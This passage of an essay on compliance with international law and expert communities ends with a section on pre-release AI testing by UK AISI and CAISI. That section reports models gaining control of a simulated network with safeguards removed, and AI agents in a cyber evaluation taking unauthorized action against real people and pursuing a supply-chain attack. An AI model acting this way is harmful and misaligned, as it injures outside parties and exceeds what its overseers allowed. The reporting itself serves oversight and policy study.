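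Posner thought Koh's examples nearly always ended with a liberal rule winning, and gave a case that didn't fit. In its Kadi judgment of 2008, the European Court of Justice refused to let a UN Security Council resolution on terrorist financing override European standards of fair procedure. The judges resisted one international obligation because they were committed to other legal principles. A defender of Koh could call this a success for those principles, but would have said the same about the resolution if it had prevailed. To make a prediction, the theory would need a way to determine which of two internalized rules is stronger before a court chooses between them.

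### A model with three costs

A small model shows why compliance by itself can't settle the argument. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose a state keeps a rule if

P + R + N ≥ G

where P is the penalty it expects for a breach, R is the loss of reputation, N is the inner cost of breaking a rule it has absorbed, and G is what it would gain from the breach. Rationalists explain compliance with P and R, while internalization theorists say that N is often above zero.

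| Gain G | Outside costs P + R | What the state does | What follows about N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | Complies | Nothing, since it would comply even if N were zero |
| 8 | 6 | Complies | N is at least 2, unless P + R was underestimated by 2 or more |
| 8 | 6 | Breaks the rule | N is below 2, but not necessarily zero |
| 5 | 1 | Complies | N is at least 4, if the estimates are right |

The first row probably describes most treaties most of the time. In the second, compliance is evidence of an inner cost, but that evidence is only as reliable as the estimate of the other costs. Nobody can measure a loss of reputation to within two units, so a rationalist can always suggest that the government feared some reaction the researcher missed. An internalization theorist who sees a breach can suggest that the norm was real but too weak. Neither explanation can be shown wrong if N is whatever remains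 after the other costs.

Guzman's model has the same difficulty. In it, other governments learn how much a state will give up to keep its word, but not why. A state that values its future deals and a state whose officials think breaking treaties is wrong may give up the same amount.

The model also treats the three costs as independent, but they may not be. In the Israeli day-care centers, a small fine seemed to weaken parents' sense of obligation. If governments react the same way, raising P by 2 could lower N by 3 and make a breach more likely.

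### Four kinds of evidence that could separate the theories

One test is to look for cases where a state gave up more by complying than it could plausibly have lost by a breach. The ABM dispute doesn't clearly qualify, because the weapons weren't ready. Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is a better case, although it concerns the spread of a norm more than compliance with a treaty. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates that the campaign cost Britain about 1.8 percent of its national income a year for sixty years, and finds that strategic interests could not explain this. Many religious Dissenters opposed slavery on principle, and governments often needed their support in Parliament.

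Slavery troubled the Dissenters' own consciences, but a minister who only wanted to stay in office faced their anger as an outside penalty. So when N is applied to a whole state, it can stand for penalties that some people inside the state impose on others. Internalization and self-interest can then both explain the same policy, the first by explaining the voters and the second by explaining the minister.

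A second test is whether compliance continues after the incentive has gone. Before eight post-communist countries joined the European Union in 2004, the EU could make them adopt its laws by withholding membership. Sedelmeier's *After Conditionality* (2008) found that during their first four years as members, nearly all of them complied better than nearly all the older members, though many observers had expected their compliance to slip. This is good evidence that the reforms outlasted the main incentive. But the European Commission could still take the new members to court, and they had built unusually efficient systems for passing EU law in order to join. Hungary and Poland also later clashed with the EU over judicial independence, so four years of good compliance don't guarantee that it will last.

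Private records are a third source of evidence. Officials who drop a plan because they think it unlawful, even though nobody would have found out, are probably acting on their own reluctance to break the law. If they discuss only lawsuits and embarrassment, fear of outside consequences is enough to explain their choice. The CIA's requests for legal cover before it used harsh interrogation methods are clearly an example of the second case. But officials also use legal arguments to win disputes with other departments, so even a secret memorandum may not reveal what its author believed.

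A researcher can also compare agencies of the same state. Foreign penalties and damage to the country's reputation fall on the whole government, so if two agencies treat a rule differently, the cause must be domestic. FBI agents objected to the treatment of Abu Zubaydah, while the CIA sought permission for it. That might reflect different professional norms, but the agencies also had different interests. The FBI needs evidence that a court will accept, and coerced statements are usually inadmissible, so it had less to gain from coercion.

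Legro's *Which Norms Matter?* (1997) examined submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and the use of poison gas in the Second World War. It found that the established habits and beliefs of each military organization explained its country's choices better than the strength of the international norm did. This supports the claim that organizations don't act only by calculating their interests. It supports Koh less, because the armed forces had internalized their own ways of fighting, which sometimes led them to violate the international rule.

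### What happens when people learn that a policy is illegal

Survey experiments avoid part of the identification problem. Researchers randomly give some people a legal argument and others none, so any difference in their answers comes from the argument. *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (Wallace 2013) reports such an experiment in a national American survey. Telling people about international legal commitments changed support for torture by about 6 percent.

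A similar experiment on solitary confinement, in April 2013, recruited 1,859 people online, nearly all of them US citizens. All of them read that prisoners can spend up to 23 hours a day alone in a cell, sometimes for years, and that supporters consider the practice necessary for discipline and safety. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that critics say the practice violates prisoners' human rights, and a third that critics say it violates human rights treaties the United States has signed. All three groups then rated a proposal to limit solitary confinement on a scale from one to six.

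The first two groups both gave an average rating of 4.13, so the general appeal to human rights had no measurable effect. The group that read about treaties averaged 4.34. The difference of 0.21 is statistically significant but small, equivalent to about a 4 percent rise in support. Support was already high, with 66 percent of the first group in favor. Republicans moved more than Democrats (0.43 compared with 0.17), but the subgroups are too small to support a firm conclusion about that difference.

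Participants also answered three questions that may help explain why people changed their minds: whether the United States should honor its treaties, whether solitary confinement was immoral, and whether American treatment of prisoners should meet international standards. Only views on international standards seemed to account for part of the effect, about 0.1 of the 0.21. This looks more like acculturation than a sense that the country must keep its promises. The evidence is suggestive at best, because participants answered these questions after giving their opinion on the proposal.

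Other experiments show that legal information can also work through outside penalties. In a September 2007 survey of 2,724 American adults, references to international law could increase support for punishing forced labor in Myanmar, which would raise the penalty a foreign government expects. In later surveys in democratic great powers, people approved more of foreign combatants who kept the laws of war, partly because they thought better of the combatants' reputation and partly because they thought fighting this way was morally right. The same fact about the law can therefore raise both R and N.

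Reciprocity matters as well. In *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, Chilton (2015) tested whether public opinion pressures a government to obey the laws of war, and found qualified support for the idea that democracies comply when they expect the other side to do the same. This fits the missile treaties better than the torture ban, which many people defend whatever the enemy does.

These studies measure people's answers minutes after they read a sentence or two. In the solitary confinement experiment, only a little over half of participants could later identify which argument they had read. Much of the effect may disappear in real politics, where people hear the legal argument along with a president's claim that the country is in danger. The samples are also narrow. *Condemning or Condoning the Perpetrators?*, an article on attitudes toward wartime violence, noted that most of this research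 concerned the United States.

We have less evidence about the people who make foreign policy. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues (2014), in *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, gave hypothetical trade treaties to 509 students and 92 American policy elites. Participants were more willing to ratify a treaty with an enforcement mechanism, but being good at thinking several moves ahead increased their willingness about twice as much. This fits the rationalist account, but the study tested willingness to join a treaty, not to keep to it when it becomes inconvenient.

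Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) compared 162 pairs of results from experiments on elites and ordinary citizens, and found smaller differences than political scientists had assumed. It is therefore reasonable to expect a legal argument to have a modest effect on officials too. That effect may not change policy, since law and public opinion can move in different directions. American law against torture became stricter while public support for the ban probably weakened.

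### Where interests come from

Koh's main reply is that the rationalists take a state's interests as given, when the legal process helps to shape them. In the model, G is a fixed number. But a country that stops making land mines loses the factories that would lobby for them, and its officers train to fight without them. After twenty years, it may have little to gain from using mines. Someone who studies it then will see a coincidence of interest and conclude that the ban did nothing. But coincidence of interest describes a country's interests at one moment, and it is an alternative to Koh's explanation only if it also explains how those interests arose.

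The reply is sound but incomplete, because interests change for many reasons besides legal argument. The army may have found a better weapon, or a party that always disliked mines may have won an election. To support Koh, a historian would have to show that the legal argument came first and that officials changed their plans because of it.

Rationalists reply that rational choice theory allows for an aversion to breaking promises. An official who hates breaking promises is as rational as one who hates losing money. A government might even have selfish reasons to develop such an aversion. If others believe that its courts and ministries will hold it to its word, they will offer it better terms, so it gains by writing a treaty into domestic law.

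If "self-interest" covers every motive an official might have, the claim that internalization is only self-interest is true by definition, and no evidence could count against it. If "self-interest" means fear of penalties and hope of gain, the claim could be false, and the British campaign against the slave trade suggests that it sometimes is. A modeler who can set N to any value can explain anything, so N has to be measured separately, through private records or the way officials behave when the other costs change.

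Even if everyone accepts N, people can still disagree about whether officials weigh the cost of breaking a rule or have absorbed the rule so fully that they don't consider breaking it. A government that weighs costs should leave a treaty soon after the gain from leaving exceeds them, while one that complies out of habit may not notice that leaving has become worthwhile until a crisis, a new leader or an ambitious official raises the question, and may then change course suddenly.

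The Baltic states and Poland are a small test of this. Their defense ministers did not recommend leaving the landmine treaty until about three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. One would expect such a delay if the ban had become a default that took time to question, but also if cautious governments were watching the war, consulting their allies and working out whether mines would help.

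## When have communities of experts changed what states do?

A government needs to know roughly what a treaty's disadvantages are before it can weigh them. In the 1970s, no cabinet could work out for itself whether a gas in spray cans was destroying the ozone layer, or whether a missile defense would make nuclear war more likely, so officials had to ask specialists. The political scientist Peter Haas argued that these specialists can change what a government believes its interests to be, and therefore which rules it will accept.

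Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to a special journal issue on the subject, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognized expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for what counts as valid knowledge, and a common policy project. Scientists who wanted to protect the ozone layer, for instance, valued health and the natural environment and believed that chlorine from industrial chemicals broke down ozone. They judged evidence by the standards of atmospheric science, and their project was to limit those chemicals.

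A group needs all four to count as an epistemic community. Economists share methods but not aims, so they are a profession, though Haas thought a school such as the Keynesians could qualify. An interest group has common aims but may have no agreed account of causes. Haas argued that an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if new findings undermined its causal beliefs, while an interest group would carry on. This is a good test in principle, but new findings seldom refute experts' beliefs so clearly. Koh used the term more loosely for the coalition that defended the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty.

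### From uncertainty to a post in the ministry

In Haas's account, experts gain influence when leaders are unsure what to do, often after an accident or a discovery. At such times, existing procedures give little guidance, and leaders may not know which policy would help them stay in power. Specialists explain what is causing the problem, how it affects other issues and who would gain or lose from each response. They also tell leaders which options won't work, and the leaders choose from those that remain.

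Some of the experts then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where they can keep shaping policy after the crisis has passed. If this happens in several countries, their governments are likely to adopt similar policies. Haas had earlier studied the Mediterranean Action Plan, which coastal states adopted in 1975 to control pollution. He found that the plan strengthened ecologists inside their own governments, who then pressed those governments to comply and to accept stricter rules. This is close to Koh's idea of internalization, with scientists playing much of the role that Koh gives to lawyers.

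Leaders sometimes consult experts for cynical reasons, such as to justify a decision they have already made or to have someone to blame. Haas thought experts could still steer policy in these cases. He didn't claim that their advice had to be correct, and he conceded that their effect on what states do remains "strongly conditioned by the distribution of power internationally".

### The ozone layer

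In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) rose into the stratosphere and released chlorine that destroyed ozone. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. The United States banned most spray-can uses in 1978, but an international convention of March 1985 set no limits. Two months later Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply each spring. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialized countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments later agreed to stop using them altogether. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), the protocol has halted 99 percent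 of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) partly credits a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials for the rules on these chemicals. Its members collected evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. Haas argued that the network affected both the timing and strictness of the rules.

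A chart based on his work, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists Rowland, Molina and Farman alongside Robert Watson of NASA and Richard Benedick of the State Department, the chief American negotiator. Benedick's inclusion shows how good the scientists' access was, but it also weakens the evidence for their influence. If the negotiator belonged to the community, it is partly true by definition that the community shaped the negotiating position. A historian would need to show that the scientists had convinced Benedick of his views.

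Governments tightened the rules as the scientific findings got worse, which is better evidence that they were listening to the experts. When they signed in Montreal, scientists had not yet settled what caused the Antarctic ozone losses. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003) describes major changes in scientific understanding after the signing. In March 1988 an international panel under Watson reported that ozone was also declining over the populated northern latitudes, and in 1990 governments agreed to a complete phase-out.

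### Did the chemical industry decide the matter?

The main objection is that experts win only when powerful interests agree with them. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) applied this objection to DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, arguing that the company's pursuit of profit, the political impact of the ozone hole and the threat of US regulation together shaped the international rules. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and a treaty could create a market for more expensive replacements. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reports that DuPont had about a quarter of the CFC market in the late 1970s and in 1980 patented a process for making the leading substitute.

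DuPont's interests clearly mattered. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, found that firms such as DuPont and its British competitor ICI were important in shaping governments' negotiating positions. European governments had access to the same published science as the US government, but they and their CFC producers resisted deep cuts for longer.

But DuPont's interests don't explain the timing well. If the patent had been enough, the company should have started asking for regulation in 1980. It cut back its research on substitutes soon after that year and did not support international limits until 1986. In early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, after Watson's panel had reported, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, although its commercial position had hardly changed in the three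 weeks between.

The scientists probably changed what DuPont stood to gain, because their findings made regulation likely, and a company that expects regulation would rather sell the replacement than defend the old product. DuPont's change of position then made a strict treaty much easier to reach. This is consistent with Haas's account, which includes the manufacturers among those the experts informed. Koh gave the rationalists the same reply, that interests are partly a result of the process, and the dates support it here.

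### American strategists and the ABM Treaty

Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) applies the theory to nuclear weapons. Nobody had experienced a nuclear war, so leaders' expectations about one depended on abstract models supplied by a small group of American strategists and scientists. Around 1960, members of this group, including the economist Thomas Schelling, argued that two enemies could both gain by limiting weapons that tempted either of them to strike first. Several colleagues who shared their views took posts in the Kennedy administration. They and others also presented the argument to Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences, a series of private meetings on disarmament.

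The hardest idea to accept was that defending one's own cities could be dangerous. When Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967, Kosygin rejected it and said defensive weapons were moral. Five years later his government signed the ABM Treaty. In September 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, listed the treaty among six agreements he thought had resulted from Pugwash proposals. He was describing his own group's achievements to his superiors at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, so he had a reason to exaggerate.

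Other explanations leave less room for the experts' influence. Neither country had a defense that worked well, and the Soviet Union had reason to fear an expensive race against American technology. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the search for a stable nuclear balance isn't enough to explain arms control, which the superpowers also used to contain challenges to their joint dominance. That motive explains why they wanted agreements but not why they chose to limit defenses. A limit on defenses makes much more sense to a government that already accepts the strategists' theory, so the theory probably influenced the content of the treaty more than the decision to have one.

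### Soviet physicists in the 1980s

Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* examines the Soviet side of the Cold War and argues that private peace networks mattered in ending it. Many observers credit the Reagan administration alone and think these networks had little influence. American and Soviet officials were inclined to dismiss the scientists involved as amateurs, according to a review of the book in *Physics Today*.

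Three of the physicists, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), recall in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* that Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy, set up a committee of scientists after Reagan announced his missile defense program in 1983. Velikhov had built high-powered lasers, so he knew their limits. Roald Sagdeev led committee studies that recommended preparing much cheaper countermeasures instead of copying the American program. The Soviet Union never built a full counterpart, though it tried to launch a mock-up of a laser station in 1987. A government short of money might have made the same choice without the studies.

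The physicists' work on nuclear testing had a clearer effect. Mikhail Gorbachev, whom Velikhov advised, stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. American opponents of a test ban claimed the Soviets could hide explosions in deep caverns, while Soviet officials feared inspectors would spy. At a Moscow workshop in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that scientists from both countries run seismic stations around each other's test sites. Velikhov got his government's approval over a weekend. By July, American seismologists were in Kazakhstan with instruments that recorded higher frequencies than usual, which helped distinguish explosions from earthquakes.

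In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop all but the smallest American nuclear tests if the Soviets reciprocated. But Reagan wanted to keep testing and wasn't looking for advice, and it took six more years to find enough votes in the Senate. In Moscow, by contrast, the scientists needed to convince only one leader, who already listened to them.

Velikhov also arranged for American visitors, including three members of Congress, to see a radar near Krasnoyarsk that the United States considered a breach of the ABM Treaty. They concluded that it was for early warning, not for directing a missile defense, but its location still violated the treaty. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation and the government began to demolish the radar. This is one of the few cases in which contact between experts preceded the correction of a known breach. But the American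 government had been demanding that the Soviets correct it for years, so the correction can't be attributed to the visit alone.

### Climate science

Climate scientists have had more formal access to governments than the ozone scientists did. In 1988 governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose member states approve the summaries of its reports line by line. Climate scientists have long agreed that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, but by the mid-2020s annual carbon dioxide emissions from these fuels were more than 60 percent higher than in 1990.

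A defender of Haas could reply that the panel lacks a common policy project. Its mandate is to assess the evidence without recommending policies, and its members disagree about carbon taxes, nuclear power and how much rich countries should pay. That is a fair reading of his definition, but if every unsuccessful group is judged not to have been an epistemic community, no failure could count against the theory.

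The cost of acting is a simpler explanation. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell substitutes to the same customers. Nearly every industry uses fossil fuels, and most oil companies had no patented substitute that a ban would help them sell. Climate science did change what governments say, what agreements they sign and what they measure, but it has had much less effect on how much fossil fuel their countries burn.

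### The biologists who broke a treaty

Millionshchikov's list of Pugwash successes also included the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development and possession of biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official documents. By 1974 the Soviet government had created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization that hid a new weapons program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

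By participants' accounts, leading scientists helped to start it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who held the same rank in the Academy as Velikhov, persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons and that Soviet biology was falling behind. Party ideology had held back genetics for decades, and military money offered a way to rebuild it. Much like Haas's experts, Ovchinnikov defined a problem that politicians didn't understand, offered a solution and gained the means to carry it out. How experts use such influence depends on their values and incentives.

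A defector, rather than international contact, exposed the Soviet biological weapons program. After anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Richard Nixon to give up biological weapons, at first found this explanation plausible. He went to the city in 1992 with a team that proved it false, but by then Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, had defected to Britain and described the program.

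Ken Alibek, deputy director of the Soviet bioweapons agency Biopreparat, later said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. In December 1991 he toured former American weapons sites, saw that the work had stopped, and changed his mind. He left for the United States the next year. An earlier visit might have raised the same doubts, but the Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections.

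### What the successful experts had in common

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, argued that the concept of epistemic communities had hardly developed since 1992 and that researchers had applied it too narrowly, mostly to scientists and in single case studies. She wanted to include other professions, such as diplomats and military officers, and to treat influence as a matter of degree, depending partly on a group's cohesion. Comparing cases helps address the reliance on single case studies, although five well-known cases are far from a representative sample.

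| Case | Agreement among experts | Access to leaders | Independence from the regulated | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Strong by 1988 | Early in Washington, later in Europe | High | Ozone levels and chemical production |
| ABM Treaty | Broad, with prominent dissenters | Good in both capitals | Partial | Large radars and launchers, by satellite |
| Nuclear test monitoring | Broad, except on very small tests | Good in Moscow, limited in Washington | Partial | Explosions, by seismometer |
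| Climate | Strong on causes, weak on remedies | Formal access nearly everywhere | Mostly high | Emissions, fairly well |
| Soviet biological weapons | Untested, because the work was secret | Good, but only in Moscow | None | Almost nothing |

Agreement among experts helps, but the climate case shows that it isn't enough. Experts also need access to the governments on all sides, since a group that influences only one government can at best restrain that one. In the Soviet Union, their influence also depended heavily on a patron. After 1989 foreign scientists could talk to many more Soviet politicians, but no single ally could turn their proposals into policy as Gorbachev had.

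The importance of experts' independence from the people a rule restricts is harder to judge. Ovchinnikov had no such independence, and his advice brought money to his own field. But Velikhov had worked on the weapons he advised against, which made him more convincing to his government. Experts seem to need the freedom to give unwelcome advice without losing their income or position. That freedom is hard to secure for AI researchers whose employers a treaty would regulate.

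How much states give up by complying explains the outcomes almost as well as these conditions do. CFCs had substitutes and missile defenses worked badly, while giving up fossil fuels is expensive. The Soviet biological program fits this explanation less well, because the weapons had little proven military value and the United States had publicly given up its own. The lack of any way to check compliance probably mattered more in that case. A seismometer in Kazakhstan could record an explosion whatever the Soviet government said, but a fermenter that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines.

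## How has testing before release spread among AI labs and governments?

Outsiders can't examine an unreleased AI model unless its developer gives them access. Since 2023 a growing number of companies have granted this access, and a norm has formed that outsiders, usually government scientists, should test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities and failures before the company releases it. This is called pre-deployment testing. No treaty contains the norm, so it has spread through promises, imitation, pressure and domestic law.

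The table lists the main steps and the most likely mechanism behind each, using Goodman and Jinks's terms. The choice of mechanism is a judgment based on public statements and timing, because no private records like the British files on the Genocide Convention are available yet.

| Date | Step | Likeliest mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven American companies promise the White House outside testing | Acculturation, with regulation as an implied threat |
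| November 2023 | 29 governments meet at Bletchley Park; Britain and the United States announce institutes | Persuasion at first, then acculturation |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments | Acculturation |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic sign agreements with the US institute | Persuasion, and a wish to avoid stricter rules |
| November 2024 | Ten members launch an international network of institutes | Acculturation |
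| February and June 2025 | Britain and the United States rename their institutes | None: new governments change the purpose |
| August 2025 | EU testing duties for the most capable models take effect | Coercion |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign agreements with CAISI | Acculturation and persuasion |
| August 2026 | The White House completes a voluntary cyber-testing framework | Persuasion, with an implied threat |
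| September 2026 | The White House asks two companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US review | Coercion, short of a legal order |
| October 2026 | Britain announces that its access is secure | Persuasion between governments |

### From Bletchley Park to the first agreements

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 29 governments, including China's, agreed to cooperate on the risks of frontier systems. A smaller group of governments and companies, without China, backed government testing of new models before release.

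Canada is an example of how the idea of a testing institute spread. In *Champagne explores Canadian AI safety institute, touts country's role on 'transformative technology'*, Hemmadi (2023) reported from the summit that the Canadian innovation minister was considering an institute and wanted to see whether allies would license the most advanced models. Canada created its institute a year later, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). Watching what allies do before choosing a policy is typical of acculturation. But ministers were also unsure what AI could do, and Haas expects governments to listen to experts when they are unsure.

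At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess their models' risks before release, to publish thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not to release a model whose risks they couldn't keep below those thresholds. They could still decide when to involve governments or other outside testers. Companies as different as Microsoft, Samsung and China's Zhipu probably signed because breaking the promises carried no penalty, while refusing to sign would have made a company stand out from its rivals at a well-publicized meeting.

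UK AISI had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024, according to its list of publications. It tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access to new models before and after release. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

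The companies' leaders gave different reasons for signing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Jackson that the institute's expertise would help the company find and reduce risks. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, stressed that testing should happen at the national level. That same week California's legislature was passing an AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed, and a federal agreement strengthened the case against state regulation. Clark's reason suggests persuasion and Altman's self-interest, though each company may have had both motives.

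### The network and its joint tests

The international network began in November 2024 with ten members, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and Canada. *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, a company announcement from Scale AI, raised the possibility that developers could test a model once and share the results with institutes around the world.

The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their findings in November and December 2024. Several network members also ran joint exercises to compare their methods. One exercise, which AISI described in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. These exercises help institutes measure the same thing in the same way, but they don't determine whether a company may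 release a model.

Few of the network's members have a leading AI developer. They resemble the countries in Finnemore's study that set up science policy offices regardless of the state of their science. They do have a practical reason to want an institute, since their citizens use the same American models, but an institute can do little pre-deployment testing unless foreign companies cooperate. Canada's institute got access to OpenAI's internal protocols only after news that the company had banned a mass shooter from ChatGPT without alerting the police, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). The domestic scandal seems to have done more than network membership to secure that access.

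### New names and a narrower purpose

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave more weight to crime and national security. On June 3 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes Lutnick's complaint that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation.

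CAISI has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that in late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

The change of president in 2025 tested the norm harder than any of the summits. Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI within a week of taking office and could have closed the institute created under it, but its staff went on testing frontier models under voluntary agreements. This supports Koh's claim that routines can outlast the leaders who set them up. But the new administration also changed the purpose of the testing. According to NIST's official description, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, the center's national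 security testing is limited to demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The center is also supposed to assess rival countries' systems and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

### The agreements of May 2026

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of leading developers that had accepted American government testing to five. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The government had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the new administration's priorities.

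Microsoft announced a partnership with UK AISI at the same time. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said testing for national security risks depends on expertise that only institutes like UK AISI and their partner agencies have, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. This is a credible reason for the partnership, because a company can't easily hire people with classified knowledge of weapons.

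The timing suggests that peer pressure mattered too. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to testing nearly two years earlier. In April, UK AISI had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at multi-step cyberattacks. After that, a large developer that refused testing would have stood out.

### What a test consists of

The developer gives the institute access to a model, often a version close to the one it plans to sell, and the testers try to get dangerous behavior out of it. They usually want a version without its normal safeguards, because a model's refusal to plan a cyberattack shows that the safeguards work, but not what the model could do for someone who got around them. According to Edwards, developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or no safeguards, and some of the work takes place in classified settings with experts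 from other agencies.

In one published evaluation, UK AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13, 2026, and OpenAI released the model in the middle of that month, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The test, called Zero Energy, simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and deliberately left no route for an attacker.

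The models started with a network connection but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed.

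These results don't show that the models could break into any given company, because the testers had switched off OpenAI's safeguards and the network had automated protection but no human defenders. A misconfigured router also gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. But UK AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post, and a larger budget or human help might have improved the models' performance. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

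UK AISI published the results on December 1, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. The British government doesn't promise to publish every test or even name the models it has tested. When a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 which companies had provided early access, the minister declined to give "a running commentary" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The American center publishes less. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the Trump administration stopped it from releasing its model assessments in June 2026. A joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, still appeared in July. By November the center had no permanent head, and its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Broadband Breakfast,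 cited two former officials who said the government had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

Testing a model without its safeguards is also risky. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations. It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on. The institute has since tightened its security, but companies now have a legitimate reason to ask how well a government can contain the models they hand over.

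### Can a bad result stop a release?

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can forbid a release. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked what the British government could do if UK AISI found that a model posed a serious risk of helping people to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In his answer, published on Parallel Parliament, the minister cited procurement law, existing protections against chemical and biological incidents, and the institute's cooperation with companies. He named no power to delay or ban the model. Transformer pointed out that no company or federal official in the United States has to follow CAISI's advice.

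A test can still improve a product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. Combined with another technique, the flaws let an attacker take control in about half of attempts. OpenAI says such work has led to real security improvements. CAISI had early access to the system but did this testing after release, so the finding led to repairs rather than a delayed release.

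The US government blocked models in 2026, though no CAISI test required it to. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer described the decision on Mythos and Fable as the outcome of a struggle among people close to the president. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but to have had little influence on the decision.

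### American review first

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI and cybersecurity that called for a testing framework. The White House completed the framework by early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies can choose whether to take part.

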